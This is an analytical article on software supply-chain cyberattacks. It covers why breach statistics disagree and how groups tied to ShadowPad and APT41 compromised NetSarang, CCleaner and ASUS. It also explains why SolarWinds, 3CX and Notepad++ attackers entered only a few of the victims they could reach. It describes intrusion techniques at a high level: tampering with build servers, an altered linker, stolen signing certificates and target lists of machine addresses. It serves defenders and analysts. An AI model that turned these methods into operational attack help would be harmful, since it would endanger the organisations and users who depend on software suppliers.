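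The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any particular percentage. I would not put weight on the difference between 2% and 5%, but only a large error would reverse a lead of this size. Counting operations instead of victims might well widen the lead, since one compromised supplier can produce many cases. But it would also count each mass-exploitation campaign only once, which would narrow the lead. The flaw Mandiant encountered most often in 2023 was in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and many of those cases belonged to a single extortion campaign.

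Direct exploitation may lead by this much because most attackers have no other route, rather than because they prefer it. Unpatched systems are also common. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The typical time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. An attacker who can get in through one of these flaws has little reason to spend time on a supplier.

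### Few intrusions, potentially much of the harm

Every intrusion counts equally in these percentages, however much damage it did, which can be misleading. In ENISA's 2026 figures, just over half of the incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Organisations in critical sectors told ENISA they regarded these as "noise". Financially motivated incidents made up 29% of the total, but ENISA judged them the most harmful in the short term.

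An attack on a supplier can harm organisations whose own systems were never breached. Pogorelec (2026), in *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, describes one of ENISA's examples, a ransomware attack on a Swedish IT company that left around 200 municipalities and regional authorities without systems for reporting on personnel matters. The attackers needed to enter only the IT company, and an investigator there would record one intrusion, classified by how the attackers got in. Without a second attack on a customer, the incident might not meet ENISA's definition of a supply-chain attack.

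A rare type of attack can cause most of the losses. Suppose that 97 out of 100 intrusions cost €1 million each, and the other three, which go through suppliers, cost €50 million each because they harm so many customers. Those three then account for €150 million of the €247 million total, or 61%. The €50 million is invented, and none of these investigators has published the actual figure. Intrusions through suppliers may account for a large share of the harm, but we can't calculate that share from the number of intrusions alone.

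The harm is also spread unevenly over time, so a few quiet years are a poor guide. Mandiant's figure for supply-chain compromise was under 1% for the year that ended in September 2020. Kapourellos and Eckels (2022) estimate in *How SolarWinds still affects supply chain threats, two years later* that the tampered SolarWinds software had by then given attackers a way into some 18,000 organisations.

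## Why do reports disagree so widely about how common these attacks are?

Verizon's 48% for third-party involvement is almost ten times Mandiant's 5% for third-party compromise, mainly because Verizon counts many more kinds of case.

### What Verizon counts

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* introduced an "expanded concept" of a third-party breach and adopted "the broadest possible interpretation of the term". This definition covers break-ins through a business partner, such as the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, whose attackers came in through a heating and ventilation company. It also covers thefts of data held by an outside company, tampered updates like SolarWinds's, and physical break-ins at a partner's premises.

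Verizon then added breaches in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, and called this addition the "controversial part". It left out breaches involving badly configured software, since customers often cause that problem themselves.

Verizon includes software flaws in its third-party category because customers choose their suppliers. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, said in a webinar that "your choice of vendor influences if you are vulnerable or not", according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). This makes sense for a company deciding what to buy, but it works poorly for comparing attackers' routes because it puts most direct exploitation in the same category as supply-chain compromise. An attack through an unpatched firewall counts towards both Verizon's 31% for exploited flaws and its 48% for third parties.

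In the 2026 edition, Verizon sorts the cases by the supplier's relationship to the victim:

- The supplier's software runs on the victim's systems, and it has a flaw or somebody has tampered with it.
- The supplier holds the victim's data, and the attacker takes the data from there.
- The supplier has a connection to the victim's systems, or credentials for them, and the attacker uses these to get in.

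Verizon doesn't publish the share of each, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Attackers got in through exploited flaws in 31% of 19,905 breaches, or about 6,170. That is about 28% of all the breaches in the edition, including those that began with mistakes or misuse by insiders. If all these flaws were in suppliers' products, they would account for 28 of the category's 48 percentage points. Verizon's wording implies only that most were, so the true contribution could be nearer 14 points. By the same method, exploited flaws could explain about 11 points of the category's 18-point growth between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

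The industry breakdown in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) fits this estimate, because industries with more exploited flaws also have more third-party breaches.

| Industry | Exploited flaw as the way in | Third-party involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 20% | 32% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 34% |
| Education | 34% | 40% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 61% |

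Excluding exploited flaws would still leave about 20 points, four times Mandiant's figure. Much of this probably comes from thefts of data that suppliers were holding. If a thief copies the records of 50 companies from one hosting provider, Verizon can record 50 third-party breaches. Mandiant, which investigates intrusions, might see one, at the provider, and classify it by how the thief got in.

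The category's name adds to the confusion. Verizon's announcement of the 2026 edition, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), lists the 48% at the top as "third-party supply chain breaches". A reader who saw only that line could easily conclude that attackers had compromised a supplier in almost half of all breaches.

### Borderline cases

Definitions matter most for a few well-known cases that people often call supply-chain attacks. ENISA's two-attack test settles several of them.

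Centreon fails the test because nobody compromised the company itself, but one of the press articles that ENISA cites on the case is headlined "France Reveals 3-Year Long Supply Chain Attack".

The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, fails for the same reason. The Atlantic Council mentions it in its writing on software supply chains, but the intruders got in through a known flaw that Equifax had not patched in Apache Struts, a free component for building websites.

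Log4j, a free logging component, is a little different because suppliers had built it into other products, so many organisations did not know they were running it. The flaw reached these organisations through a supply chain, but attackers exploited it directly. Log4j also shows that a flaw's fame is a poor guide to its effect on breach statistics. Verizon had expected it to cause a surge in breaches, but organisations patched quickly enough to limit the damage, and the surge came later with MOVEit.

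ENISA does not apply its own test consistently. It includes Accellion, where attackers got in through flaws in the file-transfer appliance that Accellion's customers ran. ENISA's reasons for leaving out Centreon seem to apply to Accellion as well.

Kaseya is harder to classify. Many of its customers are service providers that use its software to manage other companies' computers. ENISA published its report within weeks of the attack, when it was still unclear whether the attackers had gone through Kaseya's cloud servers or through copies that the service providers ran themselves. If they used the providers' copies, they did not need to compromise Kaseya first. Even then, the case passes the test, because the service providers were also suppliers and the attackers used them to reach their clients.

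In 2024, attackers used stolen customer logins to take data from accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. Verizon counts this as a third-party breach because the data was on a supplier's systems. But the case fails ENISA's test because stealing a customer's password is not an attack on the supplier.

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Google, Cisco and other companies. Salesforce provides sales software, and the tokens let Salesloft's Drift application into customers' Salesforce accounts without a password. This was a supply-chain compromise because the attackers attacked a supplier and then its customers, but it would not meet the Atlantic Council's definition because nobody altered any code.

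Verizon's category would take in every case in the table below. Mandiant's labels are my inference from its published definitions.

| Case | Did the attackers compromise a supplier first? | Probable Mandiant label |
|---|---|---|
| Centreon | No | exploited flaw |
| Equifax | No | exploited flaw |
| Log4j | No | exploited flaw |
| Accellion | No, although ENISA includes it | exploited flaw |
| Snowflake | No | stolen credentials |
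| Kaseya, for the service providers' clients | Yes, the service providers | third-party compromise |
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | third-party compromise |

Reports also disagree about whether to count look-alike packages, because somebody who uploads one has arguably edited only their own code. The Atlantic Council includes such packages, but ENISA excluded three cases from 2020 and 2021, including one in which a security researcher uploaded npm packages under names that well-known companies used for internal components.

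ENISA's narrower definition is better for studying attackers' choices, because an attacker can publish a look-alike package without breaking into a supplier. A company that wants to know how malicious code gets into its products has good reason to count both look-alike packages and supplier compromises.

### One campaign or a thousand victims

Counts can depend as much on what is counted as on how an attack is defined. In November 2025, the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, and reached 285 of its customers' Salesforce instances, according to Verizon. A catalogue of attacks would list this once, but a dataset of breached organisations could have more than 200 entries for it.

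MOVEit had an even larger effect. Verizon linked 1,567 breach notifications to this flaw, in an edition covering 10,626 breaches. If each notification was a separate breach, the flaw made up almost 15% of the dataset. The whole third-party category was also 15% that year, up from 9%, so a single extortion campaign may well have accounted for most of it. The match is approximate because Verizon had to identify the MOVEit cases from their timing and descriptions it called "very vague".

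Package counts are even more sensitive to the choice of unit. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, recorded a 1,444% rise in reported malicious packages from 2024 to 2025. But an attacker with a script can upload thousands of packages with almost no effort.

The number of packages can rise by 1,444% without any increase in the number of campaigns. In an invented example, 100 campaigns upload ten packages each in 2024, for a total of 1,000. In 2025 there are again 100 campaigns, but one uploads 14,450 packages while the other 99 still upload ten each. The total is then 15,440, a rise of 1,444%. There may well have been more campaigns in 2025, but the percentage alone can't show that.

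A count of malicious packages doesn't show whether anyone installed them. A registry might remove most of them within hours, while one tampered version of a popular package could reach more machines than all the others together. Some reports count malicious releases instead of packages, so three bad versions of one package count as three.

In 2020, two accounts uploaded more than 700 look-alike Ruby packages. A report could count this as one campaign, two accounts or more than 700 packages, or leave it out if it used ENISA's definition.

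### ENISA's fourfold forecast

ENISA based its forecast on eight incidents from 2020 and sixteen from 2021, which are too few to estimate the increase precisely. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate within each period, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase runs from about 1.6 times to about 11 times. Real incidents come in clusters, so the uncertainty is even greater.

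The forecast required 32 incidents in 2021, 16 of them in the second half. ENISA's list stops in early July, so a proper test would mean applying the same criteria to the rest of the year. The other counts are only rough substitutes.

Without the SolarWinds cases, the share Mandiant reported for supply-chain compromise in 2021 was at least double the previous year's. It could have been four times as high, but the exact increase is unclear because Mandiant gave the earlier figure only as under 1%. The 2023 share, reported under a different label, was no higher than in 2021.

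The Atlantic Council's catalogue gained 35 attacks between its 2020 and 2021 editions and 51 between the 2021 and 2023 editions. If attacks had quadrupled and stayed at that level, the second number should have been much larger, unless the researchers were searching less thoroughly. Attacks probably did increase around 2021, but there is no good evidence of a lasting fourfold rise.

### What inflates the counts, and what shrinks them

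Publicity is probably the main reason the figures are inflated. Verizon acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter its dataset, and extortion groups routinely disclose breaches by naming victims who refuse to pay.

Verizon changed how it collected cases between its 2025 and 2026 reports. Its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* used only a sample of the available ransomware cases, so that they would not overwhelm the rest of the data. For the 2026 edition, Verizon "doubled down" on collecting data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. The number of breaches rose from 12,195 to more than 22,000, and the number with third-party involvement rose from roughly 3,700 to more than 10,000. Attackers may have targeted suppliers more often, but collecting more large campaigns would raise the third-party share even if they had not, because such campaigns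 tend to use one widely sold product or service.

Many of the companies that publish these statistics also have a commercial reason to prefer large numbers, because they sell security products or services. A broad definition gives them a more alarming figure. The Verizon report for 2025 recommends tools for managing third-party risk, and a company that sells such tools supplied some of the data for the 2026 edition. This doesn't make the figures false, and Verizon prints its definition in full, but headlines rarely have room for a definition.

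Other biases make the counts too low. In an appendix to the 2026 edition, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue points out that a breach appears in Verizon's data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, it met the criteria, and a contributor had access to it. Supply-chain compromises can easily go unnoticed. A customer who receives only a first-stage implant may see nothing wrong, particularly if the attackers never return. Classified breaches are also less likely to reach Verizon, so espionage against governments is probably underrepresented.

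Other cases go uncounted because suppliers don't disclose them. ENISA observes that publishing the details of an attack helps others defend themselves but can hurt the company's finances and reputation. If a supplier never discloses that its customers' keys were stolen, the customers' investigators will probably attribute the resulting intrusions to stolen credentials. Verizon says investigators sometimes can't find out where a credential came from, and suggests an unnoticed phishing attack as one possibility. The credential could also have been stolen from a supplier.

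These biases affect different attackers, so they don't simply cancel out. Extortionists announce their victims while spies try to stay hidden, so breach statistics probably exaggerate the criminal share of supplier attacks and understate the state share. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points at its most precise, covers only random sampling error, not these biases.

### How to read the next statistic

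A few checks are enough to make sense of most new figures:

- Find out whether a flaw in a supplier's product counts. If it does, the figure includes direct exploitation and can't be used to compare the two routes.
- Look for the denominator. "Half of all attacks" could mean half of all breaches, half of those with a known vector, or half of a list that contains only supply-chain attacks.
- Take out the largest campaign and recalculate. If the trend disappears, it was probably the work of one group.
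- For any increase, check whether the publisher changed its definition, its contributors or its way of collecting data.
- Compare the number of unexplained cases with the number blamed on suppliers. If a third of cases are unexplained, as in Mandiant's 2024 data, even a small fraction of them could double a 5% share.

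## Why have groups using ShadowPad returned to the supply chain so often?

Case reports are better than breach statistics for showing whether the same attackers keep going back to suppliers, because the statistics rarely identify the attackers. One series of reports covers several years. In 2017 and 2018, intruders tampered with NetSarang's server-management tools, the PC-cleaning program CCleaner, ASUS's update software, and at least two video games. Investigators connected these attacks partly through ShadowPad, a backdoor that several Chinese groups now share.

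### How several groups came to share a backdoor

An intruder installs ShadowPad after getting into a network and uses it to control computers there. It is modular, meaning that a small core program loads plugins for particular jobs, such as recording keystrokes or copying files, and the operator can send more later. Hsieh and Chen, in *ShadowPad*, date it to 2015 and describe it as the successor to PlugX, an older backdoor that was sold publicly.

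They concluded that ShadowPad's developer sells it privately to a few customers. They had found an early copy of the program that operators use to manage infected machines. It had fixed controls for each plugin and no way to add new ones, which would be odd if several groups were building the tool together. Most of the roughly one hundred ShadowPad samples they examined had fewer than nine plugins, just enough to install the backdoor and communicate with it, so the developer probably charges extra for the rest. These conclusions are inferences from the design and from the likely developers' history of selling malware.

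APT41 is Mandiant's name for a group that spies for the Chinese state and also steals for its own profit. According to the Japanese security company Trend Micro, APT41 used ShadowPad first, and other Chinese groups obtained it in 2019. The American security company Secureworks also dates the wider use to 2019, and links some of the users to China's civilian intelligence ministry and others to China's army.

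Finding ShadowPad on a network is therefore good evidence of a Chinese group, but it does little to identify which one. Kaspersky's report on the ASUS attack called ShadowPad "a powerful threat actor". Anyone who still treats the tool as an actor will attribute many groups' attacks to one. The best-known supply-chain attacks happened before 2019, so a single group may well have carried them out. Hsieh and Chen attribute the NetSarang and ASUS attacks to a small team within APT41, but say only that it "allegedly" attacked CCleaner too.

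### NetSarang, CCleaner and ASUS

On 18 July 2017, NetSarang unknowingly released new versions of all its products with a backdoor hidden in them. According to Kaspersky's *ShadowPad* (2017), the code sent the attackers the names of the computer, its user and its network every eight hours. If a machine interested the attackers, they could reply with a command that switched on the full backdoor.

A financial institution noticed strange requests coming from a system that handled transactions and asked Kaspersky for help. Dark Reading's *Server Management Software Discovered Harboring Backdoor* dates the discovery to 4 August, 17 days after the release. Hundreds of companies used the software, but Kaspersky knew of activations only in Hong Kong. The attackers may have wanted few victims or run out of time. Kaspersky's account does not establish how they got into NetSarang.

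Much more is known about CCleaner, because the antivirus company Avast bought its maker, Piriform, that same July and later investigated the break-in. Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform* (2018) reports that the intruders logged in to a developer's unattended workstation at five in the morning on 11 March 2017, using the remote-access program TeamViewer. They entered the right password on the first attempt, and Avast suspects that the developer had reused a password that leaked from another service.

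The next night they moved to a second computer. On 12 April they installed ShadowPad on four machines, including the server that turned Piriform's source code into finished programs. They had compiled this copy eight days earlier, apparently for Piriform specifically, and it recorded what staff typed. The first tampered version of CCleaner appeared on 2 August, nearly five months after the break-in.

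Brumaghin, Gibb and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's research team, alerted Avast on 13 September. By then 2.27 million customers had downloaded the tampered program. Talos examined files from the attackers' server, whose logs covered only four days, and counted more than 700,000 infected machines, 20 of which had received a second-stage implant. Investigators then found a backup that the attackers had kept. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* used it to report that 1,646,536 machines in total had contacted the server and 40 of them, about one in 41,000, had received the second stage.

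The 40 computers belonged to technology and telecoms companies, but the attackers may not have got any further into those companies' networks. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) suggests that the attackers meant to install ShadowPad next, although Avast had found it only at Piriform, not on any customer's machine.

Clues about the attackers' location conflicted. Talos found the server's clock set to Chinese time. Avast found that the operator's 83 logins followed a regular working day, with little activity at weekends, and best fitted a time zone three or four hours behind China's. Avast warned that such clues are easy to fake, and that several people in different places could have produced the same pattern.

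The ASUS attack, which Kaspersky named ShadowHammer, ran from at least June to November 2018. The attackers took a 2015 ASUS program, replaced part of it with their own code, signed it with ASUS's certificates and sent it out through ASUS's update servers. Kaspersky discovered the attack on 29 January 2019, seven to eight months after it began.

The code checked each computer's MAC address, a number that identifies its network adapter, against a built-in list. If the address matched, the code downloaded a second stage, and otherwise it did almost nothing. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 target addresses from over 200 samples. These addresses show only which computers the attackers were looking for, although the figure is often quoted as the number of victims. Kaspersky did not learn who the final victims were or how the attackers knew the addresses in advance.

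The code's reach is also uncertain. Kaspersky found it on the computers of 57,000 of its users, and Kaspersky (2019) estimated that it had affected more than a million people in total. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives about half that total.

Kaspersky searched for similar code and found it in signed software from three other Asian companies, including games from Thailand and South Korea. There the attackers had got into the development process. Kaspersky recovered an altered copy of Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins pieces of code into a finished program. Whenever a developer used it to build a file with a particular name, it added a malicious library. Kaspersky also found an updated version of ShadowPad inside the network of a company whose software the attackers had abused.

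| Attack | Access gained at the supplier | Reach | Known yield | From release to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSarang, 2017 | source code | hundreds of companies | activations in Hong Kong | 17 days |
| CCleaner, 2017 | build server | 2.27 million downloads | 40 computers sent a second stage | 42 days |
| ASUS, 2018 | signing certificates and update servers | 0.5 to over 1 million computers | unknown, with over 600 addresses targeted | 7 to 8 months |
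| Games, 2018 | development tools or source code | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Later cases are less clearly supply-chain attacks. In September 2022, an installer for E-Office, a government application, infected two organisations in Pakistan with ShadowPad two days apart. Trend Micro considered a supply-chain attack possible, partly because the genuine installer was not publicly available. But the attackers could also have obtained a copy, altered it and tricked people into running it.

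In early 2025, the security company SentinelOne found ShadowPad at the firm that handled computer hardware for SentinelOne's staff. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* does not determine whether the intruders were targeting the firm or its customers, and it found no sign that they had reached SentinelOne.

### What made it worth repeating

Attackers had been inside Piriform, the maker of CCleaner, for four months when NetSarang released its tampered software, and the tampered CCleaner followed two weeks later. If the same team was behind both, it ran the two operations at the same time instead of waiting to see how one worked out. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* dates the group's supply-chain compromises to December 2014, March and July 2017, and June and July 2018. Four of the five dates fall within sixteen months, so this looks more like one sustained effort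 than a series of separate returns to the supply chain.

APT41 had also learned many of the necessary skills before its supply-chain attacks. Its members started out in 2012 by stealing from video game companies, and Mandiant believes that breaking into the systems where those companies built their games taught them how to insert code into other companies' updates. Once the group had this skill, compromising another supplier would have taken less work than the first.

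Reusable tools helped, but not all of them gave attackers a particular reason to target suppliers. ShadowPad spares its users the work of writing a backdoor, and some groups stopped developing their own once they had it, but it saves the same work however they break in. The altered linker, by contrast, is useful only against companies that build software, and the attackers could aim it at another product by changing a file name.

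Stolen certificates can stay useful for a long time. The two from ASUS were hard to revoke because they had signed at least 3,000 genuine files, and ASUS was still signing new software with one of them a month after Kaspersky's warning. Certificates are useful outside supply-chain attacks too. APT41 stole one from a medical-device company and used it to sign malware for an intrusion at a biotech company.

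Access to one supplier can also help attackers reach another. Avast's logs show that the CCleaner attackers were interested in internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, any of which could have given them access to many more victims. In 2019 ESET warned a large Asian maker of mobile hardware and software that the Winnti Group (ESET's name for attackers that include ShadowPad's early users) had broken in. According to SecurityWeek, ESET's researchers thought the group might have been preparing a supply-chain attack. These cases suggest intent, but neither Avast nor Kaspersky established that access to one of the suppliers in the table had led to another.

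Stealth may be another motive. Vanderlee (2022) told a US congressional commission that when Chinese spies go through suppliers, victims find it harder to detect and prevent intrusions. The ASUS attack fits this explanation, but NetSarang's customers were protected within weeks because one of them examined its network traffic closely.

### The same groups without suppliers

In early 2020, APT41 ran a large campaign that attacked organisations directly rather than through a supplier. *This Is Not a Test* (Glyer, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 20 January and 11 March, the group tried to exploit Citrix appliances, Cisco routers and a Zoho computer-management program at more than 75 organisations. The targets were in at least 20 countries and in industries from banking to oil.

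The Zoho attacks show how quickly a group can exploit a published flaw. On 5 March a researcher published the flaw along with code that demonstrated it. Zoho released a fix on 7 March, and the next day APT41 started using the flaw against more than a dozen organisations. It broke into at least five of them. Its exploit contained a string unique to the researcher's code, so the group had probably copied that code. The malware it installed was also publicly available, including a trial version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences.

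Glyer and colleagues could count only their own company's customers, and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found further victims in separate data. Even so, the campaign's known victims number in the same range as those of the supply-chain attacks, and the attackers went from a published flaw to a compromised network in days rather than months.

APT41 kept breaking in through internet-facing web applications. From May 2021, Mandiant tracked its intrusions into US state government networks. The group entered at least six, according to ITPro's *China-backed hackers compromised six US government networks*. It used a zero-day in an application called USAHerds for some and the Log4j flaw, which was already public, for others.

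Most recent ShadowPad intrusions seem to have begun through gateways or VPNs. SentinelOne traced the backdoor to more than 70 organisations between July 2024 and March 2025, and suspects that the attackers most often got in by exploiting Check Point gateways, a type of edge device. Trend Micro counted 21 target companies in activity that appears to overlap, since it and SentinelOne found the same command server. In the two cases that Trend Micro investigated directly, the intruders logged in to a VPN through an administrator's account with a weak password.

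Trend Micro's *Inside Shadow-Earth-053* describes another set of intrusions, dating back to at least December 2024, against governments and critical infrastructure in at least eight countries. The attackers mainly exploited flaws, public since 2021, in Microsoft Exchange email servers. Their copy of ShadowPad lacked newer features for avoiding analysis, so they probably had only an old version of the program that generates it. Groups like this could obtain the backdoor without learning how to compromise a software company.

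### One method among several

The clear cases of supply-chain compromise involving ShadowPad are concentrated in 2017 and 2018 and are probably the work of one team. The groups that acquired the tool later have few recorded supply-chain attacks and many recorded exploits of servers and edge devices, so the record does not show that ShadowPad's users prefer the supply chain. Attributing all of this activity to a single "ShadowPad" attacker would combine the first team's skill with the other groups' persistence, though perhaps no single group had both.

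Even APT41 used other methods during the period when it was compromising suppliers most often. It sent a phishing email to a pro-democracy media organisation in Hong Kong in October 2017, a month after the CCleaner attack became public. In June 2018, as the ASUS attack was starting, it sent phishing emails about a cryptocurrency gaming platform under the name Tom Giardino, apparently borrowed from an employee of the game company Valve. Kaspersky found the same name on the online documents that ShadowPad used that year to find its command servers. The same operators were therefore probably using both phishing and supplier compromise at the time.

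The apparent move away from suppliers after 2018 is less certain, because tampered software can go unnoticed for months and some attacks may still be undiscovered. APT41 could also have lost access or staff, or found enough victims through newly published flaws. The 2020 campaign supports the last explanation, because the group already knew how to compromise a supplier but chose to copy someone else's exploit.

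## Why do state operations infect thousands of customers and then enter only a few?

The CCleaner attack infected a huge number of customers, but the attackers entered only a few of them. State-linked groups have followed a similar pattern in several later attacks, including the one on SolarWinds.

### How attackers narrow down their victims

A typical operation has five steps:

1. The attackers hide a quiet first-stage implant in a supplier's product.
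2. The implant sends back details that identify each machine.
3. The attackers compare these details with what they are looking for. Some write the choice into the code instead, as the ASUS attackers did with their list of MAC addresses.
4. They send a second-stage implant to the machines they have chosen, and an operator starts working inside those networks.
5. They leave the other machines alone or switch the implant off there. An implant left in place may be useful later, but somebody may also find it.

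### SolarWinds

Orion, the SolarWinds product that the attackers altered, monitors an organisation's network and often has access to most of the systems on it. About 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used it, according to a regulatory filing quoted by Krebs on Security (2020).

The attackers were inside SolarWinds by January 2019 at the latest. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they spent at least nine months studying the company's systems and reading some employees' email before testing, in October 2019, whether they could insert code into Orion. They then planted a program on the system that turns source code into finished software. This program added the first-stage implant, SUNBURST, to each new version, so the attackers did not have to touch the source code. SolarWinds released the tampered versions between March and June 2020, at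 least fourteen months after the break-in.

On the networks they chose, the attackers used SUNBURST to install a second program, which loaded the commercial tool Cobalt Strike. Herr and colleagues point out that keeping these tools separate from SUNBURST helped hide the SolarWinds compromise, because a victim who found one of them would not necessarily trace it back to Orion. The attackers then abused Microsoft's login systems to reach cloud email accounts. Email was the goal in every case publicly known by March 2021.

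SolarWinds disclosed the attack on 13 December 2020 and said the next day that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed a tampered version. The 5 January *Joint Statement* (2021) by CISA, the FBI and two intelligence agencies called the operation an intelligence-gathering effort. The agencies believed the attackers had gone further with "a much smaller number" of these customers, including fewer than ten federal agencies. At a White House *Press Briefing* (2021) on 17 February, the deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

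SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had used SUNBURST to hack fewer than 100 customers. This is compatible with Neuberger's figure of 109 victims if hers covers the whole campaign. CISA thought that 30% of the victims might have been breached without the use of SolarWinds software, and removing them leaves about 76.

The 18,000 figure also overstates how many customers the attackers could reach, because it counts downloads. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. Neuberger called the operation "broad and indiscriminate", while SolarWinds considered it highly targeted. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the attackers distributed SUNBURST to everyone who downloaded Orion but entered very few of their networks.

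The security company Malwarebytes was among the victims that did not use SolarWinds software. The intruders reached its email by abusing applications with privileged access to its Microsoft cloud accounts. They also tried and failed to get into the email of CrowdStrike, another security company, through the account of a firm that resold Microsoft services. At Mimecast, the stolen certificate could have exposed up to 3,600 customers, but Mimecast believed that the attackers had targeted only a "low single-digit number" of them. The attackers therefore pursued few of the customers they could reach through either SolarWinds or Mimecast.

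### 3CX

3CX makes internet phone software and has more than 600,000 customers. One of its employees installed X_Trader, a financial trading program that Trading Technologies had discontinued in 2020 but still offered on its website. North Korean attackers had tampered with the program. They stole the employee's credentials and, as SecurityWeek reports, entered 3CX's network two days later. They then compromised the systems 3CX used to build its Windows and Mac programs. MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes this as the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise leading to another.

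Trading Technologies objected to that description. It told Zero Day, in *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, that it had never supplied 3CX and had no relationship with the company. If so, the attackers may well have been targeting traders and reached a software company by luck. Infecting many customers is useful to attackers who do not yet know who their victims will be.

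The tampered 3CX program waited one to four weeks before contacting the attackers. It then fetched a tool that collected system details and browser history, which could help show whether a user worked with cryptocurrency. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (2023) found infected installations worldwide, with the most in Brazil, Germany, Italy and France. Fewer than ten machines received Gopuram, the full backdoor, and the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. Kaspersky attributed the attack with medium to high confidence to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

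### Bybit and Notepad++

In 2025, North Korean attackers stole about $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by going through the company that provided its wallet software. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes the theft without naming either company. The attackers tricked a developer at the wallet provider, took over the developer's machine and inserted code into the web interface of Bybit's multi-signature wallet, which requires several people to approve a transfer. The code altered only the transactions that Bybit initiated. The attackers did not need to identify machines or deliver a second stage, and they never directly touched Bybit's systems.

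Attackers were selective in a different way with Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers. Its maintainer, Don Ho, disclosed the attack in February 2026 in a statement that the French academic security team CERT-Renater circulated as *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026). From June 2025, attackers who had broken into the project's web host could redirect certain users' update requests to their own server, and older versions of Notepad++ did not properly check downloads. The attackers lost access to the hosting server when the company updated it on 2 September, but credentials they had stolen worked until 2 December.

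Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes about a dozen machines belonging to a government body in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT provider in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) attributes the attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group, an attribution that The Hacker News (2026) describes as made with medium confidence.

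### Reach and yield side by side

| Attack | Reach | Known yield | Ratio of yield to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | 1.6 million machines | 40 machines | 1 in 41,000 |
| ShadowHammer (ASUS), 2018 | 0.5 to over 1 million machines | unknown | unknown |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | up to 18,000 customers | fewer than 100 customers | about 1 in 180 |
| Mimecast, disclosed 2021 | up to 3,600 customers | a few customers | roughly 1 in 1,000 |
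| 3CX, 2023 | unknown share of 600,000 customers | fewer than ten machines | unknown |
| Bybit, 2025 | unknown | one customer, $1.4 billion | unknown |
| Notepad++, 2025 | about a dozen machines | about a dozen machines | about 1 in 1 |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | several thousand machines | about a dozen machines | 1 in a few hundred |

The ratios depend heavily on who uses the product. Most people who install a PC cleaner would not interest a spy, so the CCleaner attackers would have had a tiny ratio even if they had entered every company they wanted. In the DAEMON Tools attack, only about 10% of the affected systems belonged to organisations. If "several thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000, the attackers sent the backdoor to between one in 25 and one in 42 of the organisations' machines, which is far less selective than the table suggests.

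Vanderlee and Carrera found only a handful of attacks on software makers' code or updates in 2025 and early 2026, mostly espionage with deliberately limited targets. Their count excludes attacks on open-source packages, which were far more numerous. They also describe two more widely distributed attacks, probably by criminals. In one, attackers used car dealers' websites to trick visitors into installing malware. In the other, code on online shops' pages stole payment details. Card thieves can profit from almost any shopper, so they have no reason to limit their attacks to a few.

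### Why enter so few?

One possible reason is a shortage of operators. An operator has to find a way through each network and work out what is worth taking, and at least some of the commands in the DAEMON Tools attack were probably typed by hand. The SolarWinds attackers entered fewer than 100 customers through Orion in the nine months between the first tampered release and discovery, or at most about eleven a month. That may be all a small team could handle, but nobody outside the team knows how large it was. The 3CX attack also fits this explanation, because the attackers collected browser histories automatically from many machines but used the backdoor, which needs an operator, on very few.

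Attackers also have reason to fear discovery, because one alert victim can expose the whole operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each victim had an independent 1% chance of noticing. Attackers who entered 100 networks would have a 37% chance of staying hidden (0.99^100), while those who entered 1,000 would have about a 0.004% chance. Second-stage implants do attract attention. Kaspersky opened an investigation into a Gopuram file on 21 March 2023, about a week before the 3CX attack became public.

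Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because a customer can notice the first-stage implant too, as one did in the NetSarang attack. An attacker who cared only about secrecy would send the tampered code only to the intended victims. The Notepad++ attackers could do this because they controlled the response to each update request. The SolarWinds attackers had altered the product itself, so every customer who downloaded it got the same file.

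Attackers lose more by being discovered when getting into the supplier took a lot of work. The SolarWinds attackers had spent more than a year preparing, and would have lost much of that work if a customer had raised the alarm in the first week. Kaspersky believes that the Notepad++ attackers chose their victims narrowly, and changed their tools about once a month, partly to avoid losing their access. The hosting company's logs support this view, because they record the attackers trying to exploit a flaw again after the company had fixed it.

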